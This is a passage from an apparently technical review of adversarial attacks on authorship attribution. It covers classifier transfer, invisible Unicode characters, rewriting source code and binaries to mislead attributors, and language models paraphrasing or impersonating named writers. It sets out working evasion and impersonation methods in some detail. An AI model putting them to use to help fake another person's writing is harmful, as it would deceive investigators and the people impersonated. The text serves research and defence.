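| Random forest, retrained | 1.6 | 28.2 | 18.4 |
| Ensemble, retrained | 7.4 | 29.1 | 71.9 |
| Logistic regression | 1.6 | 5.8 | 15.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 20.6 | 18.4 | 52.9 |
| Support vector machine in JGAAP | 5.0 | 24.0 | 32.0 |
| Average of all eleven | 18.3 | 21.7 | 38.0 |
| METEOR similarity | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

On average, the edits made with the ensemble transferred 1.7 times as well as those made with the random forest and 2.1 times as well as those made with the support vector machine. But these averages include opponents of the same type as the internal attributor. The 93.7% comes from testing against the same classifier that Mutant-X used internally, which a writer would almost never have. Against the eight opponents of other types, the averages are about 33% for the ensemble, 19% for the random forest and 12% for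 the support vector machine. The ensemble still did best, but those eight opponents identified the author of about two-thirds of the texts edited with it.

The random forest result is the most discouraging for a writer. The opponent was another random forest trained on the same texts and features, but different random choices during training were enough to limit transfer to 28.2%. Knowing the opponent's type of classifier and its training texts therefore helps a writer much less than querying the trained attributor itself, although both would belong in the same cell of Gröndahl and Asokan's table.

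Part of the ensemble's advantage may come from heavier editing. Its METEOR score was 0.36, compared with 0.42 for the random forest and 0.40 for the support vector machine, so its texts differed more from the originals. Haroon and colleagues also let Mutant-X use all its rounds instead of stopping at the first wrong answer, to push texts further from the true author. A fairer comparison would stop all three versions at the same similarity to the original and then measure transfer. Some errors may also be unrelated to the edits, because an opponent can misclassify an unedited text. This can hardly matter for logistic regression, which misclassified only 1.6% of one set of edited texts, but it might for Naive Bayes, whose lowest error rate in the table is 18.4%.

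Ensembles whose members disagreed more transferred worse, although Haroon and colleagues had expected them to work better. This is probably because Mutant-X uses changes in confidence to choose its edits, and an ensemble whose members often disagree has low confidence even in correct answers, which makes its confidence a poor guide. Giving each classifier one kind of feature, such as punctuation or letter pairs, didn't help either. Average transfer was 37.1%, compared with 38.0% when features were chosen at random.

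All the opposing classifiers were trained on the same authors' passages, so, as in Kuleshov's experiments on reviews, transfer might come from an author's real habits or from chance patterns that all the classifiers learned. The experiment also represents, at best, an attacker with access to the classifier's training data, so transfer to a classifier that an employer trained on a different collection of emails could be lower.

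### Characters that readers can't see

Some edits don't change how the text looks. A computer stores each character as a number, and characters with different numbers can look the same on screen, such as the Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic lookalike. Other characters are invisible and have no width. They have proper uses, such as controlling how letters join in some scripts, but a writer can also put one in the middle of an English word.

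If "whilst" has a hidden character after the "w", a program that counts words doesn't count it as "whilst", so the word loses its weight, just as a misspelled one does. A program that splits text at unusual characters might count "w" and "hilst" instead. The hidden character also changes the tokens a language model receives, as a typing error does. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) cites a study by Creo and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the characters with look-alikes changed the tokenization 70% of the time.

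Attributors that use character sequences are less affected by hidden characters. Inserting one after the "w" in "whilst" breaks only one of the word's four three-character sequences. It also creates two new sequences that contain the hidden character, but an attributor with a fixed list of sequences will ignore them.

Dilworth has published several experiments with hidden Unicode characters. The first, *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025), altered a short abstract by Eric Hughes, an advocate of online privacy, in seven ways, some of which combined hidden characters with translation or paraphrasing. Dilworth measured the effect with Burrows's Delta, the average difference between two texts in their standardised rates of common words. A higher Delta means a less similar style, so a successful disguise should raise it.

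The original abstract had a Delta of 2.78 against Hughes's other writing, and every altered version scored lower, between 2.11 and 2.58. The version with only hidden characters scored 2.36. The estimated probability that Hughes was the author rose from 6% to as much as 16%. Dilworth suggests that a large change in Delta may be a sign of success, but these changes were in the wrong direction and, by this measure, made Hughes's authorship slightly easier to detect. The original was a poor match to begin with because the main reference texts were mostly nineteenth-century novels by authors such as Charles Dickens.

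### The claim that a third of the words is enough

In *StegoStylo* (2026), Dilworth concludes that hiding a character in 33% or more of the words "seemingly ensures authorship obfuscation". The experiment used one nine-word sentence, "Privacy for the weak and transparency for the powerful." Dilworth made nine copies, hiding a character in one word of the first, two words of the second, and so on up to all nine. A verification program then compared each copy with the original sentence. Its score, from 0 to 1, depends on how consistently a candidate's writing is closer to the test text than writing by other people, called impostors. The copies with one or two altered words scored 0.91, the copy with three scored 0.22, and those with seven or more scored 0.

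The only candidates in this test were the altered copies, with no other writing by the author or anyone else, so the scores can only rank the copies by their similarity to the original sentence. The copy with three altered words scores lower than the copies with one and two because it shares fewer words with the original. If those two copies had been left out, it would probably have scored much higher. The drop at 33% therefore depends on which copies were compared and doesn't measure how well an author is hidden.

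Another test in the same paper used writing by Hughes and two other authors, John Gilmore and Timothy May. After a combination of alterations to a text by Hughes, the program rated him the least likely of the three to have written it. This wasn't a successful attack by the usual definition, because the program had already attributed the unaltered text to the wrong author, scoring Gilmore 0.84 and Hughes 0.51.

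Dilworth's study of look-alike characters also used a single sentence, of eight words, and placed the threshold at three words (37.5%). Whether the replaced letters were vowels or consonants made little difference. Extending the result to longer texts, Dilworth estimates that a writer would have to alter about 38 words out of 101.

Such a percentage can't be a general rule, because the effect depends on which words change and how much evidence each one gives. In the *Federalist Papers*, for example, if Hamilton hid a character in a random third of his words, about two-thirds of his uses of "upon" would remain on average, and his rate would still be about 12 times Madison's. He would do better to alter every "upon" and leave most other words alone.

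A useful test would start with several hundred words by each of many authors, all of which the classifier attributes correctly before any edits. It would then change different shares of the words and report the classifier's accuracy with and without cleaning the edited text first.

### Cleaning the text first

A program can delete every zero-width character before it counts any features. This restores the original text exactly, so the attributor's output is the same as it would have been without the attack. Unlike these insertions, synonym swaps can remove evidence of authorship, because an investigator who finds "while" can't tell whether it replaced "whilst".

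Look-alike letters take slightly more work to reverse. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard numbering of characters, publishes a list of confusable characters. A program can use it to change a Cyrillic letter inside an English word back to the Latin one. The list may miss some substitutions, and a careless program could damage real Russian or Greek words in the same document. In studies that Dilworth reviews, look-alikes often fooled detectors of machine-written text, but Macko and colleagues found that preprocessing easily detects and reverses such edits. Dugan and colleagues found that look-alikes lowered one detector's performance by 0.3% and that of the others by an average of 40.6%. Cleaning could explain this gap, though the figures alone don't show that it does.

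The hidden characters often disappear even if no investigator removes them. Some websites strip them, and retyping a document or scanning a printed copy also removes them. If they survive, they can draw attention to the writer, because there is almost no ordinary reason for English text to contain an invisible character in the middle of every third word.

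## Program code, where unchanged meaning can be tested by running it

Human readers have to judge whether a paraphrase keeps its meaning, and they often disagree. Two versions of a computer program are easier to compare, because anyone can run both on the same input and check whether the outputs match. Programmers also differ in how they lay out code, name variables and build loops, and attributors can identify them by these habits. Code is therefore the clearest test of whether an attributor fails when only the form of a text has changed.

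### One loop written two ways

This C++ fragment adds up n prices:

```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    total += price[i];
}
```

So does this one:

```
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    total += price[i];
    i++;
}
```

A code attributor may use three kinds of features, and the rewrite changes all of them:

- **Layout**, such as line breaks, indentation and the position of brackets. Three lines become five.
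- **Lexical features**, which are counts of words and symbols. The count of "for" falls by one and that of "while" rises by one. Every other count stays the same, but many symbols have new neighbours.
- **Syntactic features**, which come from the program's abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts nest inside one another. In the first version "i++" belongs to the head of the loop, and in the second it is a statement in the body.

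### What a passing test leaves open

Suppose the body of the loop began with "if (price[i] < 0) continue;", which skips negative prices. In the first version, the computer still carries out "i++" after a skip, but in the second it skips "i++" as well, so i stops increasing and the program runs forever. A test with only positive prices would miss this.

Tests show only that two programs agree on the inputs tried, while a proof of equivalence covers every possible input. No general method can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, but a programmer can prove that a particular kind of rewrite is safe under stated conditions. For a rewrite that turns a "for" loop into a "while" loop, these might include conditions such as the loop containing no "continue" and nothing else nearby using the loop variable's name.

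In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) designed their rewrites to preserve what a program does. When tested, every rewritten program gave the same output as the original on the test file for its task. They acknowledge that this isn't strict equivalence. One of their rewrites replaces a text variable of any length with a fixed-size array (1,000 characters in the published example), so a longer input could break the rewritten program but not the original.

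### Searching for a disguise

Their programs were solutions by 204 authors to the same eight problems from the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming contest. The researchers trained the attributors on seven problems and tested them on the eighth, so an attributor couldn't succeed just by recognising an author's usual subject, as it can with essays.

They also ran all the files through a program that standardises layout, because layout is easy to change. An attributor that used only layout identified 27.5% of the authors before this step and 4.5% after it.

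The attack has 36 kinds of transformation. Some change loops or move a block of code into a separate function. Others change variable types, rename variables, or replace one output command with another. The 36 kinds allow more than 60 million sequences of five steps, so the attack can't try them all. It also can't just pick the best transformation at each step, because a single transformation often doesn't change the attributor's scores.

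Quiring and his co-authors therefore used Monte-Carlo tree search, a method that also helped the program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. The starting point of the tree is the current file, and each branch is a transformation. One round of the search has four steps:

1. The program follows the branches to a version of the file that it hasn't explored yet. It alternates between favouring branches with high average scores, branches with few visits and branches whose scores vary most.
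2. From that version, it creates several random sequences of up to five transformations and submits each resulting file to the attributor.
3. It adds these sequences to the tree. Sequences that begin with the same transformation share a branch.
4. It records each score at every version on the path back to the starting point.

After a set number of rounds, the program applies the transformation whose branch has the highest average score and starts a new search from there. It stops when the attributor outputs the answer the attacker wants or when the scores no longer improve.

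Suppose, with invented scores, that an attacker wants the attributor to name author B. Changing a "for" loop to a "while" loop gives B a score of 0.02, and then changing the printing command as well raises it to 0.40. Renaming a variable instead gives 0.05. A greedy search would rename the variable, because that gives the best score after one step. Tree search would change the loop, because the scores on that branch average 0.21.

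The researchers attacked two attributors, a random forest that used lexical and syntactic features and a neural network that used only lexical features. The table gives percentages.

| | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original files | 90.4 | 88.4 |
| Accuracy under untargeted attack | about 1 | about 1 |
| Untargeted success rate | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Targeted success rate, with two files by the target | 77.3 | 81.3 |
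| Targeted success rate, without such files | 71.2 | 69.1 |

The targeted results come from 20 programmers, each imitating the other 19. The two extra files supplied names and definitions that the target tended to use, and helped more against the neural network, which relied heavily on such words.

All these attacks used the attributor's scores. In a harder test, the attacker had to develop the imitation against a substitute random forest trained on different files by the same authors. The imitation still succeeded 52% of the time. Attacks transferred much less well between random forests in Haroon's prose experiment, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why.

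The original files averaged 74 lines. Most untargeted attacks added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, and most imitations affected ten or fewer. These edits often altered about half of the random forest's features, partly because its weighting scheme spread the effect of each change across many features.

To find out whether the edits looked plausible, Quiring and colleagues showed files to 15 computer science students and professionals. Each participant saw three unmodified files for reference and then judged six others, knowing that three of them had been modified. They were right in 54 of 90 judgements, or 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants may have noticed something, but the study is too small to settle it. Every file a participant saw was by a different author, so the study doesn't show whether a colleague who knew the author's usual code would notice the change.

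### Adding code that never runs

In *SHIELD*, Abuhamad, Jung and colleagues (2023) leave the original code alone and add code that never runs. In one example, the program sets a variable to 10,000 and contains a loop that runs only while that variable is below zero. It is easier to be sure that such an addition is harmless than to check a rewrite of working code.

They tested this on 200 Code Jam programmers and six attributors, including the two methods that Quiring's team attacked. The attributors misidentified between 5.3% and 15.8% of the files before the attack and at least 98.9% after it. Adding just two lines pushed the error rate above 92% for every attributor.

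Targeted attacks succeeded 67% to 78% of the time when the attacker had no samples of the target's code, and 77% to 82% of the time with two samples. In a smaller comparison with 20 programmers and a limit of 20 attempts, this method and Quiring's each hid the author more than 97% of the time. Adding code was better for imitation when the attacker had no samples. Rewriting was better when samples were available because it could copy the target's names and definitions.

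The attack must have fooled the attributor rather than removed the evidence, because every line by the original author is still in the file. An investigator who recognised the dead code could delete it and recover the original. To prevent this, Abuhamad and colleagues ran the finished file through a program that makes code hard to read. Attributors trained on such scrambled code still named the right author for at least 94.8% of the unattacked files, but the attack hid the author about as often as before. Imitation became less reliable but still succeeded more than half the time.

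### Compiled programs

A compiler translates a C++ program into machine instructions that a computer can run. The resulting file, called a binary, no longer contains the comments or layout, but some of the programmer's habits are still detectable in it. In *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification*, Meng, Miller and Jha (2018) attacked a random forest that identified authors from binaries. The table gives the results, in percentages, for different numbers of candidate authors.

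| Authors | Attribution accuracy | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 88 | 88 |
| 15 | 100 | 93 | 51 |
| 30 | 89 | 98 | 47 |
| 50 | 86 | 100 | 31 |
| 100 | 82 | 100 | 14 |
| Average | 91 | 96 | 46 |

The averages obscure the effect of the number of candidate authors. With more candidates, hiding authorship becomes easier, as the spurious-token theory suggested for prose, but imitating a chosen author becomes harder, because the classifier has to score that author above all the others.

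Meng and colleagues knew everything about the attributor they attacked, which makes this a worst case for its owner. They calculated which feature counts would produce a wrong answer, then edited the binary to match. Many sets of counts are impossible. For example, a binary can't contain the instruction pair "push rax; push rbx" more often than it contains "push rax". Unlike Kacmarcik and Gamon, who only adjusted word counts, Meng and colleagues produced working programs.

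Some of the attributor's weakness came from a tool that treated every byte in the file as an instruction, including sections that the computer never loads. An attacker could therefore add misleading "instructions" without affecting the program. In a test with 30 authors, changing only the features from this tool cut the attributor's accuracy from 90% to 45%.

### Language models that restyle or judge code

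Language models can rewrite code without a hand-built catalogue of transformations, but they make mistakes, so testing matters more. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to rewrite solutions from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They wrote 28 prompts, each for one kind of change, such as renaming variables or reordering statements. They submitted each rewrite to LeetCode to check that it still solved the exercise, and used a separate program to check that GPT-4o had made the requested change.

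The rewrites succeeded 42.18% of the time against an older neural attributor. They succeeded less often against six of the seven language models the researchers trained as attributors. The exception was Code Llama, which the researchers could only partly retrain. These figures aren't comparable with Quiring's 99%, because here the prompts were fixed in advance and no search used the attributor's scores to combine changes.

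Adding print statements was among the most effective changes, and it shows a limit of the test. LeetCode normally checks the value a solution returns, so a version that prints extra lines can pass even though its visible output has changed.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (Pordanesh and Tan, June 2026) tests even older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, on ten Java samples. The models produced 160 rewrites, about a quarter of which evaded the classifier. Translating the code into C++ and back worked best of the four strategies, evading the classifier about a third of the time. But the researchers could compile and test only 80 of the rewrites. Of these, 33 failed to compile, one failed its tests and 46 passed. Only eight of the 80 (10%) both passed and evaded the classifier. The classifier also identified the project a file came from rather than its author. With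 so few samples and such old models, the study provides little evidence about what a current model could do.

Language models can also do the attribution. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether two programs had the same author, after altering one of each pair with Quiring's transformations or those of another system, RoPGen. The models were right between 53.5% and 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Warning GPT-4o that the code might be disguised raised its accuracy from 65.5% to 70% in one setting, but in several others the warning made no difference to accuracy or lowered it.

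In 11 of the 12 settings without a warning, the models missed more than half of the disguised same-author pairs, so Choi and colleagues' view that these results show promising robustness seems generous. The models did better at rejecting imitations, partly because they tended to answer "different" regardless of who wrote the programs. With the simplest prompt and Quiring's transformations, Gemini gave that answer for 96 of the 100 different-author pairs and 83 of the 100 same-author pairs.

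### How far the results apply to prose

In experiments on prose, an attributor may have failed because the edits damaged the text. The code experiments largely rule this out. An attributor's accuracy can drop from 90% to 1% while the programs give the same test outputs as before, and the experiments with added code show that it can fail even when all the original evidence is still in the program. Both findings make it more plausible that at least some failures on prose are also not caused by damage to the text.

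The success rates don't carry over to prose, because few words have an exact equivalent the way a "for" loop does. A computer ignores variable names and comments, but a person reading a letter may notice any word in it. Prose has no real counterpart to code that never runs, because people read the sentences a writer adds. Hidden characters come closest, but an investigator can simply delete them.

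A programmer's style is also unusually concentrated in a few habits. Contest programmers often reuse the same names and type definitions from one program to the next, and one transformation can change such a habit throughout a file. An essayist's style is spread over hundreds of small choices, many of them about very common words. Changing 7% of an essay's words therefore might not hide its author, even though changing five lines out of 74 can hide a programmer.

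## Language models that rewrite whole texts

A language model can reword a whole essay in one step, changing hundreds of the writer's small habits. Given the sentence "Upon reading the audit, I could only conclude that the company had altered its figures," a word-substitution program might change "conclude" to "infer" and "figures" to "numbers". A language model might write "The audit convinced me that the company had changed its numbers." This version makes the same accusation, but it drops "upon", is shorter and has a different clause structure.

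A language model usually rewrites a text without querying the attributor. Mutant-X and the attacks on film reviews searched for small edits that would change one classifier's output, whereas a model prompted for a paraphrase replaces the writer's style with its own. The edit is very large when measured in words, even when the meaning is preserved.

### Leaving one author and reaching another

A verifier that uses style embeddings measures the distance d between a disputed text and a person's known writings, and answers "same author" if the distance is below a threshold τ. To hide from it, writer A needs a new text x′ with

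d(x′, A) ≥ τ,

while someone imitating B needs

d(x′, B) < τ.

Almost any large change of style meets the first condition. To meet the second, the text must fall within a small region around B's own writing, which the imitator has to locate from samples.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) measured distances between Amazon reviews of about 700 words using LUAR, a neural network trained to give texts by the same person similar embeddings. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. A threshold of 0.26 best separated the two kinds of pair. If a language model rewrote these reviews in a style 0.4 from every reviewer's, the rewrites would be above the threshold for all of them, so they would hide who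 wrote the originals but would not pass as another reviewer's work.

### Hiding the author of one text

*StyleRemix* (2024) describes a rewriting method that changes chosen elements of style separately. The method adds small modules to a language model without changing the model's original weights. Each module shifts one element, so a user can see what is changing. The method did better overall than earlier ones in automatic and human evaluations on four kinds of text. The researchers chose two of these, presidential speeches and fiction, so that different authors' topics would match closely.

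In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) paraphrased whole passages and tested them on BigBird, a neural verifier trained on other texts by the same authors. The passages averaged about 260 words and came from fan fiction by 1,595 authors and tweets by 129 celebrities, with the tweets joined into longer texts. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct "same author" verdict to "different authors".

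The table gives success rates in percent and BERTScore, which automatically measures how much meaning two texts share by comparing their words in context. PEGASUS and DIPPER are older paraphrasing programs, and Mistral is a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Rewriting method | Fan fiction, success | Fan fiction, meaning | Tweets, success | Tweets, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 6 | 78.6 | – | – |
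| DIPPER | 80 | 77.0 | 54 | 75.2 |
| Mistral, plain request | 23 | 73.0 | 90 | 62.9 |
| Mistral, "change at most 30%" | 83 | 76.6 | 92 | 63.4 |
| Mistral, list of style features | 57 | 69.5 | 92 | 65.1 |

Given the plain request, Mistral hid few fan-fiction authors but nearly all the celebrities. Perhaps Mistral turned strings of tweets into ordinary prose, which would remove abbreviations and hashtags along with the writer's habits. The lower meaning scores for tweets fit this explanation.

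Surprisingly, Mistral hid more authors when asked to change less of the text. That prompt also told the model to think strategically, and the model may not have kept to the requested percentage, so it could have changed a larger share of the words. DIPPER had the best balance on fan fiction, hiding almost as many authors as the best prompt with a slightly higher meaning score.

### When an investigator pools several texts

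A rewrite that hides the author of one post may fail when an attributor has many posts from the same account. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) quotes a result from *Keep It Private* (2024) on unaltered Reddit comments. An attributor placed the correct author among its top eight guesses 2% of the time when given one comment and 93% of the time when given 16.

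A simple model shows why rewriting each text separately doesn't prevent this. Suppose that two people's rewritten texts still differ by d on average in some measurement, and that individual texts vary around each person's average with standard deviation σ. Averaging K independent texts reduces this variation to σ/√K, so an investigator picks the right person with probability

Φ(d√K / 2σ).

If d is half of σ, the investigator is right 60% of the time with one text, 84% with 16 and 98% with 64. If a better rewriting program halved d again, the investigator could reach the same accuracy with four times as many texts. Averaging over more texts reduces random variation in wording but preserves any small habit that survives every rewrite.

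Ma and colleagues tested this on 250 Reddit users who had posted about financial hardship. They took two sets of up to 16 posts from each user, rewrote both, and used LUAR to match each user's first set with the second. The table gives the percentage of users whose second set was among the top eight matches. Random guessing would give 3.2%.

| Posts in each set | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
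| Original posts | 45.6 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| KiP | 17.6 | 63.6 | 86.4 | 97.8 |
| JAMDEC | 8.4 | 27.2 | 41.6 | 74.8 |
| AAST | 3.6 | 11.8 | 31.8 | 60.7 |

KiP is the program from *Keep It Private*, a language model that learned through trial and reward to hide style while keeping meaning and fluency. JAMDEC generates many versions around a text's keywords and filters them. Both treat each post separately. AAST, Ma's own method, chooses the rewritten posts together:

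1. A summarising model reduces each post to its main points.
2. A language model, here Phi-4, writes four new versions from the summary.
3. The program discards the two versions closest in style to the original post.
4. From the rest, it looks for the version that gives the lowest value of 0.6 × (similarity to the same user's other set) − 0.4 × (similarity to the nearest sets by other users).

The last step lets one post compensate for another. If most of a user's rewritten posts have long sentences, the program can choose a version of another post with shorter sentences to bring the user's average closer to other people's. When Ma and colleagues removed this joint selection, linking the accounts became easier, while the scores for meaning hardly changed.

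Even so, a disguise that held the attacker to about random guessing with one post left three in five users on a shortlist of eight with 16 posts. A real writer might also get less protection, because the program pushed apart exactly the two sets of posts that the attacker then compared, whereas a writer can't predict how an investigator will divide up an account. The program also chose the posts using LUAR, the attacker's own model. AAST was still the best disguise against a separate, weaker attributor based on character and word sequences. The figure for 16 posts was 22.4% with AAST, compared with 64.3% for KiP, 39.8% for JAMDEC and 79.2% for the original posts.

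Some of the remaining links may come from subject matter, since a rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps facts such as a person's illness or debts.

To measure how well the rewrites preserved meaning, the researchers used a model that judges whether one text follows from another. For single posts, AAST scored 55.1 out of 100, KiP 65.4 and JAMDEC 20.2, so JAMDEC protected privacy at the expense of much of the meaning. With 16 posts, AAST scored 72.9, KiP 72.8 and JAMDEC 45.8. KiP and JAMDEC rewrite posts one at a time, so they shouldn't preserve meaning better in larger sets. The rise probably comes from the scoring method or the choice of posts.

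### GPT-4o as an impersonator

Zeng and Nini tested imitations by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, against six authorship verification methods. They used texts from 76 people who wrote emails at the energy company Enron, 46 people who wrote text and chat messages, and 60 Twitter users. For each collection, they took one text by someone other than the target authors and asked GPT-4o to rewrite it in each target author's style, with samples of that author's writing in the prompt.

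The study tested four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a one-sentence request. In the second, GPT-4o first generated its own detailed instructions from the samples. The third assigned it the role of an expert mimic and listed features such as punctuation, rare words and misspellings. The fourth, called tree-of-thoughts, had it propose three plans, vote for one, write five drafts and vote again.

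Three of the verification methods count or model explicit features. N-gram tracing looks for shared sequences of nine characters, the impostors method compares the target's writing with similar texts by other people, and LambdaG models an author's grammar. Zeng and Nini masked the content words for these three. The other methods, LUAR, STAR and AdHominem, were neural networks.

Each method's result took the form of a likelihood ratio, which is how many forensic scientists express the strength of evidence:

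LR = P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors).

Suppose a similarity score occurs in 1% of same-author pairs and 10% of different-author pairs. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1, so the evidence divides the prior odds of a common author by ten. The logarithm is negative for ratios below 1 and positive for ratios above 1. An imitation therefore succeeded against a method if its log-likelihood ratio was positive, while a value near zero means the result was inconclusive.

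Most of the values were negative for every collection and prompt. STAR gave the strongest evidence against the imitations, while AdHominem's values were often close to zero. The evidence against the imitations was weakest for emails and strongest for tweets. None of the elaborate prompts consistently did better than the one-sentence request.

Some methods even rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than texts by real people other than the target. On emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher in relative terms for the imitations than for real people, and that of n-gram tracing was 40% higher. Since no rejection rate can exceed 100%, LUAR's rate for real people was at most 1/1.69, or 59%, so it wrongly accepted at least 41% of the email pairs by different people. LUAR thus succeeded against GPT-4o on these emails partly because the imitations were unusually easy to reject, and it might often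 have accepted imitations in a human-sounding style.

Zeng and Nini think lexical diversity is part of the explanation. One measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. GPT-4o's imitations had higher ratios than the target authors' own texts. They also had higher entropy, meaning the next word was harder to predict from word frequencies, and they compressed into larger files because they contained less repetition. People reuse favourite phrases, and n-gram tracing depends on finding these sequences. LUAR and STAR may have been partly detecting machine-written text.

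This explanation is plausible but untested. Zeng and Nini left GPT-4o's randomness settings at their defaults, and lowering them might have made its wording more repetitive. Each collection also had only one source text, so all the imitations in it shared the same content. If that text had an unusually varied vocabulary, it could have made the imitations' vocabulary more varied too.

A verifier that rejects text for sounding like a machine would also reject a genuine letter that its author had polished with a language model. Rejecting such text protects against imitation but also helps authors hide that they wrote something.

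### Newer models and copied sentences

Models newer than GPT-4o had similar trouble. Gupta and Ishihara tested six models from late 2025 on 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their consistent style. Each model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and had to write a review of another kind of product in that person's style. An imitation counted as successful if its LUAR distance from the reviews in the prompt was at most 0.26.

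GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. The success rate was 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. A longer prompt with advice on style made little difference for most models.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Gupta and Ishihara found that, with the simple prompt, 743 of Gemini's sentences exactly matched a sentence in the person's reviews, an average of at least three per generated review. Comparing two halves of each person's own reviews gave only 58 exact matches across all 100 people. The longer prompt told the models not to copy, but Gemini's total fell only to 690. Copying can bring a text closer to its target as measured by LUAR, but an investigator with the person's known writings can find the copied sentences with a simple search.

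For five of the six models, the reviewers with the most consistent style were the easiest to imitate. How distinctive a reviewer's style was had no clear effect. All 100 reviewers were unusually consistent, so less consistent writers would probably be harder to imitate.

The models also had recognisable styles. A classifier that counted words and word pairs could tell the six models and the human reviewers apart with about 87% accuracy, and it recognised over 95% of the human reviews. Typography may explain part of this accuracy, since the list of the classifier's most useful words contains "I've", "it's" and "don't" twice each, probably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one. If LUAR also reacts to apostrophes, an imitator could get somewhat closer to human writing just by replacing them.

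### Why another study found that imitation works

Alperin and colleagues got much better results with much weaker models. They chose five prolific fan-fiction authors and rewrote other people's stories to resemble theirs. In one method, Mistral retrieved passages by the target author, described their style and rewrote the story in that style. This fooled BigBird in 35% to 75% of cases, depending on the author, with an average of 51% over the five authors. The other method, STRAP, used versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, one of which was trained to turn plain paraphrases back into an author's style. It succeeded in 11% to 77% of cases, with an average of 44%.

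Model strength can't explain the difference, because the stronger models did worse. Better prompting probably doesn't explain it either, since neither Zeng and Nini nor Gupta and Ishihara found that elaborate prompts helped much. Retraining a model on the target's writing wasn't necessary, because the Mistral method had the higher average without it.

The remaining possible explanations are the verifier and the texts. BigBird worked from passages of about 250 tokens, whereas Zeng and Nini's methods used about 2,000 tokens of known writing and 500 of disputed text. Verifiers also vary widely in quality. *Keep It Private* notes that in PAN's 2022 contest, many verifiers did worse than a simple comparison of character sequences. With fan fiction, passages retrieved from the target's stories may also have brought their settings and vocabulary into the imitation, and BigBird could then have responded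 to the subject instead of the style.

Genre also seems to matter. Zeng and Nini cite a 2025 study, *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet*, which found that language models imitated people's emails and news articles better than their blogs and forum posts. This agrees with Zeng and Nini's own finding that emails gave the weakest evidence against GPT-4o. But no experiment has varied the verifier and the genre separately. Running the fan-fiction imitations through Zeng and Nini's six methods, and GPT-4o's imitations through BigBird, would show which matters more.

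None of these imitators used the verifier's answers to improve their drafts. Claude Opus succeeded in 2.5% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who generated 100 drafts and kept the one closest to the target would have a 92% chance of success (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰). Successes probably cluster on a few easily imitated people, which would lower that figure, but single attempts still understate what a patient attacker could do. Zeng and Nini acknowledge this, and add that an imitation that fails against a verifier may still deceive a relative or colleague.

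### Language models as attributors

A language model can also identify authors. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small GPT-2 model from scratch on books by each of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They then measured how well each model predicted a book that it hadn't seen, using the average loss per token:

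loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(token | the tokens before it).

A low loss means the model gave high probabilities to the words that actually came next. In all ten repetitions of the experiment, the model trained on the right author had the lowest loss. The method also supported the accepted view that Ruth Plumly Thompson, not L. Frank Baum, wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book.

This is a much easier task than tracing a leaked memo, because each model learned from 643,041 tokens and the disputed text was a whole book. The published books were also unaltered, so the result doesn't show whether the method would work on rewritten text. A variation on the experiment suggests it would work less well. When Stropkay and colleagues replaced every word with its part of speech, the models could reliably distinguish only three of the eight authors, compared with six when they kept the content words and five when they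 kept the function words. Much of the evidence was therefore in the choice of words, which a paraphrase changes most.

Larger models can identify authors from facts as well as style. According to Ma and colleagues, Lermen and colleagues showed in 2026 that language models can link pseudonymous profiles by extracting clues from users' posting histories and matching them. A rewrite that keeps those clues is therefore a poor defence against this kind of matching.

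Ma and colleagues also tested rewritten texts on SELMA, an authorship model that takes a written instruction along with each text. The task was to match journalists' rewritten tweets with their articles, or their rewritten articles with their tweets, among 500 candidates. When the version of AAST that used the model Mistral-Small rewrote the texts, SELMA identified the right journalist only 0.9% to 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Matching across genres is difficult even without a disguise, so the rewriting doesn't account for all of SELMA's errors. The rewritten texts also kept some clues to their authors, since the right journalist ranked between 173rd and 224th on average, when random guessing would give about 250th.

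## Defence experiments and guarantees

The owner of a classifier can defend it against texts edited to fool it by training it on such texts, proving that certain edits can't change its output, or adding a program that detects edited texts. Most experiments treat the editor as an attacker, but in authorship attribution the editor may be a whistleblower trying to stay anonymous.

### Training on attacked texts

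Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters θ to make the loss small on the training texts. Adversarial training tries to make it small on the worst allowed edit of each text:

min over θ of E[max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y)],

where S(x) is the set of edited versions of x that the classifier should withstand. The inner step searches for the most damaging edit, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on it. Training repeats both steps, because each adjustment can change which edit does the most damage.

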